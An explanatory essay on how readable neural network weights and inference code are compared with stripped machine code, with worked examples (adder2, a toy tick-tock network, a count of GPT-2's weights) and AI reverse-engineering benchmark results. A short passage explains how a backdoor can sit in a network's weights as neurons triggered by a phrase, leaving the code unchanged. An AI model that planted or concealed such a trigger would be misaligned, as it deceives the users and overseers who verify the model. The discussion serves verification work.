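# How readable neural network weights and inference code are compared with compiled machine code, and what this means for verifying a model

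## What is in a compiled program, and what is in a released model?

Most software reaches its users as machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. Programmers almost always write source code, which is text in a language such as C, and a program called a compiler translates that text into machine code and saves it in a file called a binary. A developer who releases a neural network instead publishes its weights, which are the numbers that the network learned in training, and usually some inference code, a short program that loads the weights and computes an output from an input.

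Someone checking a downloaded model before relying on it can read its inference code more easily than a compiled program, because inference code is ordinary source code, usually in Python, with its names still in place. But this code makes up only a tiny part of the release, and the rest is numbers.

### A three-line function and its machine code

Dive into Systems' *Diving into Assembly*, a textbook chapter, starts from a C function that adds two to a whole number:

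```c
int adder2(int a) {
    return a + 2;
}
```

A comment above the function in the original explains in English what it is for. With optimisation off, the compiler turns the function into seven instructions totalling 15 bytes. The first column below shows the bytes in hexadecimal (base 16). The second shows the same instructions in assembly language, a readable notation for machine code. Names with a percent sign are registers, the storage slots inside the processor.

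| Bytes | Assembly | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `55` | `push %rbp` | saves a value that the calling function needs later |
| `48 89 e5` | `mov %rsp,%rbp` | marks out this function's own piece of memory |
| `89 7d fc` | `mov %edi,-0x4(%rbp)` | copies the input into memory |
| `8b 45 fc` | `mov -0x4(%rbp),%eax` | copies it back into a register |
| `83 c0 02` | `add $0x2,%eax` | adds 2 |
| `5d` | `pop %rbp` | restores the saved value |
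| `c3` | `retq` | returns to the calling function |

One of the seven instructions performs the operation the programmer intended, and its last byte, `02`, is the 2 from the source code. The third and fourth instructions copy the number to memory and straight back, a redundant step that an optimising compiler would remove.

The compiled program contains neither the comment nor the name `a`. The input is now whatever lies four bytes below the address in `%rbp`. The 32-bit register `%eax` hints at the type `int`, since the compiler would have used the 64-bit `%rax` for the longer type `long`. The name `adder2` survives in this binary, in a symbol table that accompanies the instructions. Vendors commonly strip that table before they ship, according to *Behavioral Containment* (2026), a paper on finding known vulnerabilities in binaries. A decompiler, which turns machine code back into approximate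 source code, then has to make up labels such as `FUN_0013a1f0` for a function and `param_1` for its input.

Longer programs also lose structure that a function this short doesn't have. In *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*, a review of 405 studies, Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026) describe how loops and conditions become jumps from one instruction to another, and how a data structure may appear only as reads and writes at calculated distances from some address. An optimising compiler may also paste the body of one function into another, write out the repetitions of a loop one after the other, or reorder instructions to suit the processor. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, their study of language models as decompilers, point out that many source texts compile to the same machine code, so no tool can determine from that code which one was the original. Renaming `a` to `price`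 in the function above, for example, leaves all seven instructions unchanged.

The binary is still complete, because the 15 bytes fix which operations the processor performs, in what order and on which numbers. We call this the form of a system. Compilation preserves what the program computes but discards most of what would have helped a person follow it.

### The files in a model release

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, define an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights and tokenizer, a full account of its architecture, and enough code to run it on any input. The architecture is the design of the network: which operations it performs, and how large its layers are. (Many developers would not call such a release open source, as Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed,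 open‑source and open-weight AI?*, explains, unless the training data came with it.)

Many releases follow the conventions of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download and maintains Transformers, a library of model code. According to the *Philosophy* page of the library's documentation, every model needs a configuration, model code and a preprocessor, which for text is the tokenizer.

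The configuration is a short text file of settings. The one that Hugging Face hosts for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, lists 12 layers, a width of 768, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum input of 1,024 tokens. It also names the architecture, `GPT2LMHeadModel`, but the operations that the name stands for are in the code. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) explains that most of the separate programs for running models fast therefore support only a list of known architectures, with a loader written for each.

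A network computes with numbers, so it needs a tokenizer to handle text. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. It also turns the numbers of the output tokens back into text.

A released model stores its weights in large, named tables. In the example in Hugging Face's *Loading models*, an index file places `model.embed_tokens.weight` in the first of six files and `lm_head.weight` in the last, and the weights total 29 gigabytes. An analyst doesn't get such names from a stripped binary. However, the name `lm_head.weight` shows only where the table belongs in the architecture, not what the millions of numbers in it do.

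The weights of a released model are far larger than its readable files. In one folder of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b*, the configuration takes up 376 bytes and the weights 13.8 gigabytes; OpenAI keeps readable code for the model in a separate repository. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in preview in 2026, includes its inference code. DeepSeek's file list gives the size of the code folder as 76.3 kilobytes, of which the file that defines the network takes up 38.6 kilobytes. A programmer could read the whole folder in a day. The weights fill dozens of files of 13.9 gigabytes each, and each file is about 180,000 times the size of the code folder.

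### A network with two neurons

A toy language model shows how code and weights divide the work. Suppose that its vocabulary has two tokens, "tick" and "tock", and that its job is to predict which comes next. Its inference code needs three lines:

```python
x = embedding[token]
h = relu(W1 @ x)
logits = W2 @ h
```

Its weights are twelve numbers in three tables:

| Table | First row | Second row |
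|---|---|---|
| `embedding` | tick: 1, 2 | tock: 2, 1 |
| `W1` | neuron A: 1, −1 | neuron B: −1, 1 |
| `W2` | tick: 3, 1 | tock: 1, 3 |

When the network is given the token "tick", the first line of code looks up the two numbers that represent this token, 1 and 2. The second line is a layer, a set of neurons that all work on the same incoming numbers. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight of its own and adds up the products. Neuron A gets 1×1 + (−1)×2 = −1, and neuron B gets (−1)×1 + 1×2 = 1. Doing this for all the neurons of a layer at once is a matrix multiplication, written `@` in Python. The function `relu` then replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves 0 and 1. These two results are activations, numbers that the network computes anew for each input using the same weights.

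The third line is another matrix multiplication, which produces one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The score for "tick" is 3×0 + 1×1 = 1, and the score for "tock" is 1×0 + 3×1 = 3. Raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results turns the scores into probabilities, which are 88 per cent for "tock" and 12 per cent for "tick". If the input is "tock", the percentages are swapped, so the network predicts whichever token it was not given.

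The three lines of code do not contain that method. If you swap the 3s and the 1s in `W2`, the same code predicts "tick" after "tick", again with 88 per cent probability. The swap changes the learned procedure, the method by which a trained network gets from input to output, but not the operations or their order. Here a reader can work out the procedure by hand, because there are only twelve numbers. The preview of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, in 61 layers, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and uses 49 billion of them to process any one token.

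### Training compared with compiling

A compiler starts from a procedure that somebody wrote, while training starts from a way to score the network's predictions. Developers choose an architecture, fill its tables of weights with more or less random numbers, and then have a program repeat three steps a vast number of times: run the network on a piece of text, check the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and change each weight a little in the direction that would have raised that probability.

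The swapped version of the toy network, which repeats itself, can be trained on the text "tick tock tick tock". Before training, it gives "tock" a probability of only 12 per cent after "tick". The usual training rule shifts each output weight in proportion to the error in the probability and to the activation that the weight multiplies. With a step size of 1 and the other two tables held fixed, one step changes the weights from neuron B to "tick" and "tock" from 3 and 1 to 2.12 and 1.88, which raises the probability of "tock" to 44 per cent. A second step raises it to 71 per cent. The weights moved towards alternating because alternating scores better on this text, without any programmer writing an instruction to alternate.

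Training a full-scale model is the same kind of search. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) contrast it with software engineering, where people write the instructions by hand. They say the first stage of training a general-purpose model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Olah (2023) compares training with compiling in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on reverse-engineering networks. He says software engineers go from goals to source code to a binary, but with neural networks "there was never anything like source code in the middle".

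In Olah's analogy, the weights correspond to the binary, the architecture to the processor, and the activations to the state of a program while it runs. If he is right, readable inference code does not make a network readable, because the code is closer to a manual for the processor than to the source of the program. A person could know the manual by heart without understanding a single program. Olah also guesses that any interesting real network is harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel, the very large program at the core of that operating system, though he thinks "very hard" is still well short of "impossible". He admits that he knows little about reverse-engineering ordinary software, so his guess is weak evidence.

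The missing source text also matters for checking. If a compiled program computes something other than what its source code prescribes, the compiler has a bug, and an expert can in principle demonstrate it by comparing the two. A learned procedure can't be checked this way. Even if the training program has no bugs and the weights score very well on the training text, no document states what the finished network should do with the next input.

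### What people mean by verifying a model

"Verify" covers three different questions here, and evidence that settles one of them may be worthless for the others.

A user who has a model's files can partly check whether it has the architecture its developer states by counting the entries in its weight tables. For example, GPT-2's configuration gives a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 768, so the table that turns tokens into numbers should have 50,257 × 768 = 38,597,376 entries.

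A user may also want to know whether the system answering them is the published one. Michaelov and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI offered only as a service, changed so much between March and June 2023 that their performance on a test of identifying prime numbers varied by up to 60 per cent. Somebody who runs downloaded weights has a fixed version, but its outputs can still shift with the hardware, the software version and quantisation (storing numbers with fewer bits). A product also includes more than a model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

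A system's behaviour is the outputs it gives over all the inputs it may meet. The tick-tock network has two possible inputs, so testing both covers its behaviour completely. `adder2` takes any 32-bit number, and an ordinary computer can run through all of these roughly 4.3 billion inputs. GPT-2 has roughly 10<sup>4814</sup> different inputs of full length, far too many to test, so testers have to try a sample and hope that it resembles what users will type. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how general-purpose systems perform in existing tests and how they perform in real use. Even a network that has exactly the stated form and runs from exactly the published weights may respond to some unusual input in a way that its developers did not foresee.

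The claim to test is that weights and their inference code are easier to understand than machine code. The claim has considerable support as far as form is concerned, because the inference code is a few dozen kilobytes of Python with meaningful names, while a compiler removes nearly all names from machine code. But the procedure a compiled program carries out may well be easier to understand than the one a model has learned, because somebody wrote the program's procedure down before it was compiled. A network with twelve weights is also a poor guide to one with 1.6 trillion.

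## How hard is compiled machine code to understand?

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its machine code. Security analysts do it to learn what malware steals or whether a router has a flaw, usually because they can't get the source code. It is slow work. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) watched 16 experienced analysts each retrace a recent job that had taken between several hours and several weeks. They also cite an experiment in which people needed 39 minutes on average to answer common questions about fewer than 150 lines of decompiled code.

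### From bytes to readable code

An analyst starts with disassembly, which turns the bytes back into assembly language. This is harder than the table for `adder2` suggests, because instructions on common desktop processors vary in length and nothing marks where each one begins. In `adder2`, the instruction that adds 2 is `83 c0 02`, and the next one is `5d`. A disassembler that started one byte late would miss both and read `c0 02 5d` as a single valid instruction, which rotates the bits of a byte in memory.

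Compilers also put data, such as tables of addresses, between the instructions. *XDA* (2020), a paper on disassembly with machine learning, says that in the worst case, code differs from data only in that the processor can reach it when the program runs.

Some disassemblers decode the bytes from start to finish and risk reading data as instructions. Others start at the program's entry point and follow its jumps and calls, but they cannot follow a jump whose target the program calculates while running. Pang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About x86/x64 Binary Disassembly*, tested nine open-source tools on 3,788 binaries. Following jumps and calls alone missed 49 per cent of the code on average.

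The tools fill such gaps by guessing. For example, they search for the instructions that functions usually begin with, such as the pair `push %rbp` and `mov %rsp,%rbp` at the start of `adder2`. This search found about 17 per cent of all functions in the same tests. It can fail on optimised code, where the compiler may leave out the usual opening. *XDA* gives an example in which IDA Pro, a widely used commercial tool, misses a function for this reason.

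The analyst also needs to know what kinds of data the functions handle. Machine code contains no type declarations, so tools infer types from how the data is used. If a function reads four bytes at one fixed distance from an address and eight bytes at another, it is probably handling a record with at least two fields. A decompiler combines these inferences with an analysis of how control and data flow through the program, and outputs code close to C.

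*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of decompiled code containing a backdoor, which is behaviour that somebody put in deliberately and that appears only when a particular input occurs. The code calls `FUN_00130550`, copies some bytes from the result into `local_148`, and passes them to `system`. The decompiler generated the first two names. `system` is a library function that runs a command, and its real name survives because the program has to look it up by name. An analyst who traces the copied bytes back to an incoming network packet knows that a stranger can run commands on the machine running the program.

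Language models can suggest replacements for the missing names, but not very reliably. In *Reforge*, Koller and Schmidt (2026) gave seven models decompiled functions from 15 small C programs, and the models' first guess matched the original name in only 1.9 to 7.1 per cent of cases. Some of the misses were still useful, such as "matrix multiplication" for a function named "mat multiply". The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but stronger ones existed when the paper appeared. Kohli and colleagues point out a worse problem, which is that a model asked to decompile a whole function may write fluent C that does something slightly different from the binary.

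An analyst can check such a reading by running the program under a debugger, a tool that pauses it at a chosen instruction and shows the contents of the registers and memory. Votipka and colleagues observed 16 analysts. Thirteen ran the program to test their hypotheses, and 12 of those used a debugger.

### What no tool can decide

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, sets a mathematical limit on program analysis. If some programs have a given behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

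To see why, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever delete a file. Take any program that deletes no files, and add a line at its end that deletes one. The new program deletes a file if and only if the original finishes. The checker could then determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

The theorem applies to both source code and machine code, so it is no reason to prefer one over the other. But machine code has undecidable problems that source code doesn't. *Adding Compilation Metadata To Binaries To Make Disassembly Decidable* (Engel, Verbeek and colleagues, 2026) lists several: where the instructions are, which numbers are addresses, where each function ends, and how its memory divides into variables. The paper calls the binary format "essentially a black-box".

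They also point out that the answers to all these questions were available when the compiler built the program. Their tool saves the answers in the binary, using about 17 per cent of the space that standard debugging information takes up. When they turned the binaries back into assembly language and rebuilt them, the rebuilt programs behaved like the originals in the available tests. Vendors could therefore remove much of this part of the difficulty by shipping this information with their binaries, without publishing their source code.

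Analysts succeed despite Rice's theorem because they don't need a method that works for every program. For example, they can see that `adder2` deletes no files. For larger programs, they ask narrow questions and ignore most of the code. Nearly all the analysts Votipka and colleagues observed began by listing the program's text strings and library calls, which showed them where to look.

One of them suspected that a program might read a variable before giving it a value. He followed the four paths through the function that was supposed to set the variable. Two set it, and the other two returned −1, which made the program exit before reading the variable. He had ruled out the flaw by reading a small part of the code. Checking whether a program contains anything harmful at all is much harder, because an analyst can't safely skip any of the code.

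### What AI agents can do

An AI agent here is a language model that operates a disassembler, a decompiler and sometimes a debugger by itself. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two small programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study, and scored the explanations on the same seven points. The ten best people averaged 6.7 points on one program and 5.5 on the other. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8 and 6.0, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 did about as well. These three models took 10 to 11 minutes per program, while the best people took 75 and 47 minutes.

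In the same study, replacing the decompiled code with the original source raised the average score of all nine models by 0.80 points on one program and 0.58 on the other. There was no significant gain for the group of three leading commercial models. I don't think this shows that source code no longer helps strong models, because the test had only five runs per model, and the estimated gain for this group on the first program was larger than for the open-weight models (1.07 points against 0.67). The best models also had almost no room to improve.

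BinaryAudit, a benchmark from February 2026, instead tests whether AI agents can find backdoors hidden in large programs. Grabowski and colleagues put backdoors into open-source network programs and compiled them. The agents got the binaries without source code or debugging symbols, and in most tasks had to give the address of the function that contained the backdoor. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the time, succeeded in 49 per cent of the tasks, although a skilled analyst could spot backdoors of this kind fairly easily. Across the models tested, 28 per cent of the answers on clean binaries were false alarms.

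The false alarm rate matters because most software is clean. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the results page for the benchmark, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 49 per cent of backdoors and had a false alarm rate of 17 per cent. If one binary in a thousand had a backdoor, a model with these rates would flag about 170 clean binaries in every thousand and have about an even chance of catching the bad one. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, found 46 per cent of backdoors with no false alarms. But the benchmark has only 33 tasks, far too few to establish the false alarm rate below 0.001 per cent that Grabowski and colleagues would want from a practical tool.

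Some of the failures had little to do with machine code. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it passed text to a command shell, but decided this was a normal feature of the program without checking where the text came from. A careless reader of the source code could make the same mistake.

### SRE-Bench and its two sets of results

Newer models do much better on a larger benchmark, SRE-Bench, described in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026). Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 16,900 lines each. Compiling them in different ways produced 262 binaries, each with six automatically graded tasks. In one group of tasks, the agent has to work out an unknown file format and decode archives without a single wrong byte.

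The programs are private because models do better on code they have seen before. In a side experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved every build of a lightly modified public compression program for two to three dollars each. On an original program of realistic size that did a similar job, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of eight builds and GPT-5.5 solved three, at roughly ten times the cost.

The researchers ran the benchmark in two settings. In the public setting, the models had their usual safeguards, the same tools, one attempt per binary, and a limit of six hours and 500 steps. In the internal setting, they had no safeguards or budget cap, used their developer's agent software, and made four attempts at each binary at the highest effort setting, which is the one shown in the table. A binary counts as solved only if the model completes all six tasks.

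| Model | Public: solved, of those graded | Public: share of all 262 | Internal: average single attempt | Internal: at least one of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 149 of 181 (82.3%) | 56.9% | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not run | not run | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 of 254 (31.5%) | 30.5% | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60 of 223 (26.9%) | 22.9% | not run | not run |

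The model alone does not account for the difference between GPT-6 Astra's 99.2 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 31.5 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 31.5 to 55.8 per cent in the internal setting, still counting single attempts, and to 68.7 per cent when one success in four attempts was enough. The public percentages also leave out binaries for which a run produced no gradable result. For GPT-6 Astra, this excluded 81 of the 262 binaries, largely because the model refused on safety grounds, so a customer who tried all 262 would have got a full solution for 57 per cent.

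Counting the best of four attempts also assumes that somebody can tell which attempt is right. The benchmark uses a private grader for this, which an analyst with an unknown binary wouldn't have. For 69 of the binaries, GPT-6 Astra produced both full solutions and failures, and nobody has yet tested whether it can identify the full solutions. The 88.0 per cent figure for a single attempt is therefore the better guide to what a user could rely on, though it applies only without the safeguards.

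Spence and colleagues also compared different builds of the same programs, in the public setting. Stripping the symbols, which removes the names, lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50 to 71 per cent. It lowered the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 by only 10 to 15 per cent, and did not lower GPT-6 Astra's at all. Compiler optimisation, which has long made code harder for human analysts to understand, barely affected the four strongest models. This weakens one of the main arguments for the readability of inference code, since meaningful names seem to matter less as models get better.

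Protection layers, which some vendors and malware authors add to hinder analysis, had a much larger effect. They reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.69 to 2.50 solved tasks out of six, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only 0.10, although each task it solved on protected binaries cost 1.5 times as much.

These results call for caution because the authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and because outsiders can submit models for testing but can't inspect the binaries. Real programs may also have millions of lines. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real binaries and found that, depending on the group of binaries, between 1.9 and 39.1 per cent had decompiled code too long for a model's working memory of a million tokens. Agents can read the code in parts, but they then have to choose well which parts to read.

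### Rebuilding a program instead of reading it

If the source code is available, a user can check a binary without understanding any machine code by compiling the source and comparing the result with the vendor's file. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source, tools and settings always produce the same file, bit for bit. Many builds are not reproducible, for trivial reasons such as the compiler writing the date into the file.

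A match shows that the binary came from this source, so the user can read the source instead. It doesn't show that the source is harmless or that the compiler is honest, since a tampered compiler would put the same extra code into both copies. (The counterpart for a neural network would be to retrain it, which is vastly more expensive than compiling a program.)

Publicly readable source code did not prevent a backdoor from being added to XZ Utils, a set of open-source compression tools. According to *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), the attacker's first contribution was accepted in February 2022, and the attacker was publishing releases by that December. Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, contained the backdoor. The backdoor targeted the program that handles remote logins on many Linux machines, and nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils, according to *Human-Certified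 Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

The readable source did offer some protection. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) explains that the attackers kept the backdoor out of the C code because a change there would have been obvious. They stored it among the project's test files and altered the build scripts to link it into the program, so reading all of the C code would not have revealed it.

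A reproducible build from the compromised source archive would not have exposed the backdoor either, because both copies would have contained it and matched. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) notes that C developers often make their release archives by hand, with small differences from the public repository. In a preliminary look at about 61 important Debian packages, only 10 relied directly on the repository's automatically generated archive. A user therefore also has to check that the archive matches the repository, and that somebody has reviewed the build scripts and the odd files as well as the code.

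The backdoor left evidence in the compiled program that was not in the C code. On 4 March it caused problems with Valgrind, a tool that watches how a running program uses memory, and Debian went back to an older version of the program on 28 March. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) later compared compiled copies of the compromised version and an earlier one, using language models to summarise the functions that differed. GPT-5 judged the changes malicious, while the smaller GPT-5 mini judged its own summaries of them benign. The researchers knew that there was a backdoor to find, and a single case is little evidence of how often the method would work.

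### How opaque is machine code now?

Patient analysts have long been able to get answers out of machine code, and in late 2026 the best agents can do it much faster. In the public setting, GPT-6 Astra averaged 18 minutes and $13.50 per binary, on programs that would take a human analyst far longer. For a specific question about a program of this size, a user's main obstacles may now be the model's refusals and the need to check its answer.

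The word still fits when the question is whether a binary contains anything hidden. SRE-Bench mostly tests whether agents can recover things already known to be there, and the older models tested in BinaryAudit missed about half of the planted backdoors. Newer models would probably find more, but a higher detection rate would not guarantee that nothing is left.

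## What does a model's code show that machine code hides?

A language model's inference code shows much of what an analyst has to recover from a stripped binary. It also describes a much simpler computation than most programs carry out, and I suspect this simplicity helps a reader more than the readable names do.

### GPT-2 in 174 lines

OpenAI's code for the GPT-2 network, in the copy that DagsHub hosts, is 174 lines of Python. It consists of small functions with names such as `softmax`, `norm`, `attn`, `mlp` and `block`. Without the bookkeeping, the core of it looks like this:

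```python
h = token_table[tokens] + position_table[positions]
for layer in range(12):
    h = h + attn(norm(h), layer)
    h = h + mlp(norm(h), layer)
logits = norm(h) @ token_table.T
```

The first line looks up 768 numbers for each token and adds to each a number that depends on the token's position in the text. The loop passes the result through 12 blocks. In each block, `attn` (short for attention) brings in information from earlier positions, and `mlp` applies a layer of neurons like the one in the tick-tock network to each position separately. `norm` rescales the numbers to keep them in a similar range. The last line compares the result with every row of the token table, which gives one logit for each token in the vocabulary.

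All 12 blocks run the same code with different weights, so a reader who understands one block knows the structure of the other 11. An analyst can't assume such repetition in an ordinary program, where any function may do something new.

Other programmers have rewritten GPT-2 at a similar length. RStudio's *GPT-2 from scratch with torch* (2023) implements it in fewer than 250 lines of R code. Carlini (2023), in *A ChatGPT clone, in 3000 bytes of C, backed by GPT-2*, implements it in about 3,000 bytes, including a tokenizer and his own routines for matrix arithmetic. The code that defines the transformer, GPT-2's type of network, takes up 600 of those bytes.

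Carlini's program has almost no meaningful names. Its function for multiplying matrices is `g` and the one for normalising is `s`, which are hardly more informative than the names a decompiler would generate. Someone who knows GPT-2's design can still follow the program because there is so little code. For example, one line contains the constant `.7978845` where OpenAI's code has `np.sqrt(2/np.pi)`, and both have 0.044715 nearby, so the line must be GELU, the smoother version of `relu` that GPT-2 uses.

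Inference code is easier to read than machine code partly because developers publish it as source text, but also because a forward pass, which is one run of the network from tokens to logits, is a simple program whether you read it as source or as a binary. If you compiled Carlini's program and stripped it, the best AI agents could probably reverse-engineer the binary quickly, given how they did on the far longer programs of SRE-Bench.

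Source code makes small discrepancies easier to find. To normalise 768 numbers, OpenAI's code divides the sum of their squared deviations by 768, while Carlini's divides it by 767. Carlini's normalised numbers are therefore about 0.065 per cent smaller, before the learned scaling. This difference is probably too small to change many replies. Anyone comparing the two source texts can see it, but an analyst comparing two compiled programs would have to look much harder.

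### What holds for any weights

GPT-2's forward pass consists of table lookups, additions, multiplications and a few functions such as the exponential. Nothing in it opens a file, sends a message or starts another program. It also has no `if` that examines the text. Its few conditions check things like whether results from earlier tokens can be reused. The code therefore has no branch that only a secret password would trigger, one of the things analysts look for in a suspicious binary.

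Despite Rice's theorem, a reader can verify some properties of a program this simple from its code. The forward pass deletes no files, and it finishes because each loop runs a number of times known in advance. Both conclusions hold for every possible set of weights and every input, which no amount of testing could establish.

The amount of computation is just as predictable. Each entry in the large weight tables of the blocks is used in one multiplication per token, for a total of 84.9 million. Calculating the logits takes another 38.6 million. Attention adds 18,432 multiplications for each position the token attends to, or 18.9 million at the maximum length of 1,024 tokens. The last token of a full-length text therefore takes about 142 million multiplications, whatever the text says. This count assumes that the program keeps its results for earlier tokens, as Carlini's does, and leaves out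 some minor steps. The running time of an ordinary program, by contrast, can depend on its input in any way its programmer chose.

These guarantees cover only the forward pass as written. The surrounding program does open files to load the weights, and some model file formats can run hidden code when loaded. OpenAI's code also uses TensorFlow for its multiplications, so someone reading the 174 lines has to trust that large library.

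### Counting the weights of GPT-2

The code shows where each weight fits in the model's formula. If the code defines a table with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, the number in row 5 and column 9 multiplies the fifth incoming number and contributes to the ninth neuron.

Some software that loads weights relies on the names of the model's parts. Modular's *Transformer block*, a tutorial on rebuilding GPT-2, warns that the parts must be named exactly `ln_1`, `attn`, `ln_2` and `mlp`, or the published weights won't load. Carlini's program doesn't use names. The original file is one long row of 32-bit numbers, so the program needs only the size and order of the tables.

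A user can therefore work out from the configuration how many weights the file should contain. Each block has four large tables:

- 768 × 2,304 and 768 × 768 for attention
- 768 × 3,072 and 3,072 × 768 for the neurons

Together they hold 7,077,888 weights. Each table also comes with a row of numbers that the code adds to its results, one per column, which makes 6,912 more. The block's two normalisations have 1,536 weights each. This gives 7,087,872 weights per block, and the rest is simple:

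| Part | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position embeddings | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| Blocks | 12 × 7,087,872 | 85,054,464 |
| Final normalisation | 2 × 768 | 1,536 |
| Total | | 124,439,808 |

The last step of the network adds no weights because it reuses the token embeddings. *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, an interactive page that does this sum for any configuration, gives the same total. At four bytes each, the weights should take up 497,759,232 bytes.

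If the file contains a different number of weights, the size of the difference often points to the reason:

| Difference | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| 36,096 too many | 47 unused rows in the token table |
| 7,087,872 too many | a thirteenth block |
| 38,597,376 too many | a separate table for the logits |

A padded vocabulary is harmless. Mintlify's *gpt config*, which documents a compact reimplementation of GPT-2, explains that the code pads the vocabulary from 50,257 to 50,304 because a multiple of 64 is more efficient. A thirteenth transformer block would be a serious discrepancy, since the published code would not use it. A separate table for the logits may just be a second copy of the token embeddings, which a user can check by comparing the two.

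OpenAI originally misstated the size of this model as 117 million parameters, and later corrected the figure to 124 million in a note in its repository. Anyone with the file and the configuration could have caught the error.

A matching total is much weaker evidence than a mismatch, because many changes don't affect the total. Attention divides its 768 numbers into 12 groups, called heads. Changing the setting to 6 heads would change the computation but not the size of any table. The order of the blocks doesn't affect the total either. Carlini found that the file stores them alphabetically, so block 10 comes before block 2. A program that used the file's order would load every number without an error, since all blocks have the same shape, but it would run the blocks in the wrong order.

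For current models, comparing the tables by name makes more sense than adding up their entries. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4* reports such a check on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller counterpart of V4-Pro. NVIDIA converted the model into its own format and back, then found all 35,020 expected tables in the result. (It had deliberately left out another 34,167 because they only hold scaling factors for quantised weights.) Even a complete set of names and shapes reveals almost nothing about the values. For example, DeepSeek offers V4-Pro as a base model and as a version with further training, and the two are the same size.

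### The machine and the program

Olah's comparison of weights with a compiled binary comes from his 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. In it, he calls the architecture a virtual machine, which is a program that carries out another program's instructions.

If he is right, the inference code describes only this machine, and the same machine can run very different programs. For example, the configuration that Hugging Face hosts for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists `DeepseekV3ForCausalLM` as the architecture of the part that handles text. Moonshot AI had adopted a competitor's design and trained its own weights for it. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* notes that the four V4 models share one architecture and differ only in their sizes and weights. A user can learn the architecture of all four by reading one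 program, but can't learn from it why the base version of V4-Pro behaves differently from the finished one.

*Transformers for software engineers*, a post on the blog Made of Bugs by a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, instead suggests thinking of the layers as the instructions and the weights as their operands, the values that instructions work on. In `add $0x2,%eax`, for example, the 2 is an operand. On this view, the readable code contains the program, and the weights are only its constants.

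Both descriptions fit the arithmetic, but I think Olah's is the better guide for someone who wants to verify a model. Changing the 2 in `adder2` to a 3 still leaves a function that adds a small number, but swapping a few constants in the tick-tock network turned an alternating procedure into a repeating one. When constants determine this much of what a system does, a person who knows only the instructions knows very little about it.

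This also limits what we can conclude from the missing `if`. A network doesn't need a branch in its code to treat some inputs differently. In the tick-tock network, neuron A is inactive after "tick" and active after "tock" purely because of its weights. A backdoor can work the same way, with a group of neurons that stay inactive until a particular phrase appears, and adding it wouldn't change the code.

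Olah sees a reason for hope here too. He argues that programmers can understand a program with more possible inputs than anyone could test because they can read its code, which is far shorter than a list of all the inputs and outputs would be. A network's weights are also a finite description of its behavior.

However, an analyst has to know what the numbers inside the network stand for to use this description. Reverse engineers have the same problem with a program's memory, which they must divide into variables before the instructions make sense. Dividing up a network's numbers is hard because, according to Olah, many neurons don't have a single meaning.

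### Models that choose their own path

GPT-2 sends every token through the same blocks of weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* describes the model as having 43 layers, each with 256 experts to choose from, plus a shared expert that every token uses. The router scores the 256 experts and keeps the top six. The layer then combines their outputs with the shared expert's.

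A model that picks six of 256 experts for each token in each layer has about 369 billion possible choices each time. The code states the rule for choosing, but the result depends on the weights and the text. The inference code for such a model therefore shows which operations happen and which numbers they could use, but not which numbers they do use for a given token.

The first three layers are an exception because, as NVIDIA explains, they use a fixed table that assigns experts to each token in the vocabulary. A user can look up these assignments without running the model. For the other 40 layers, the user has to run the model and record which experts the router chooses.

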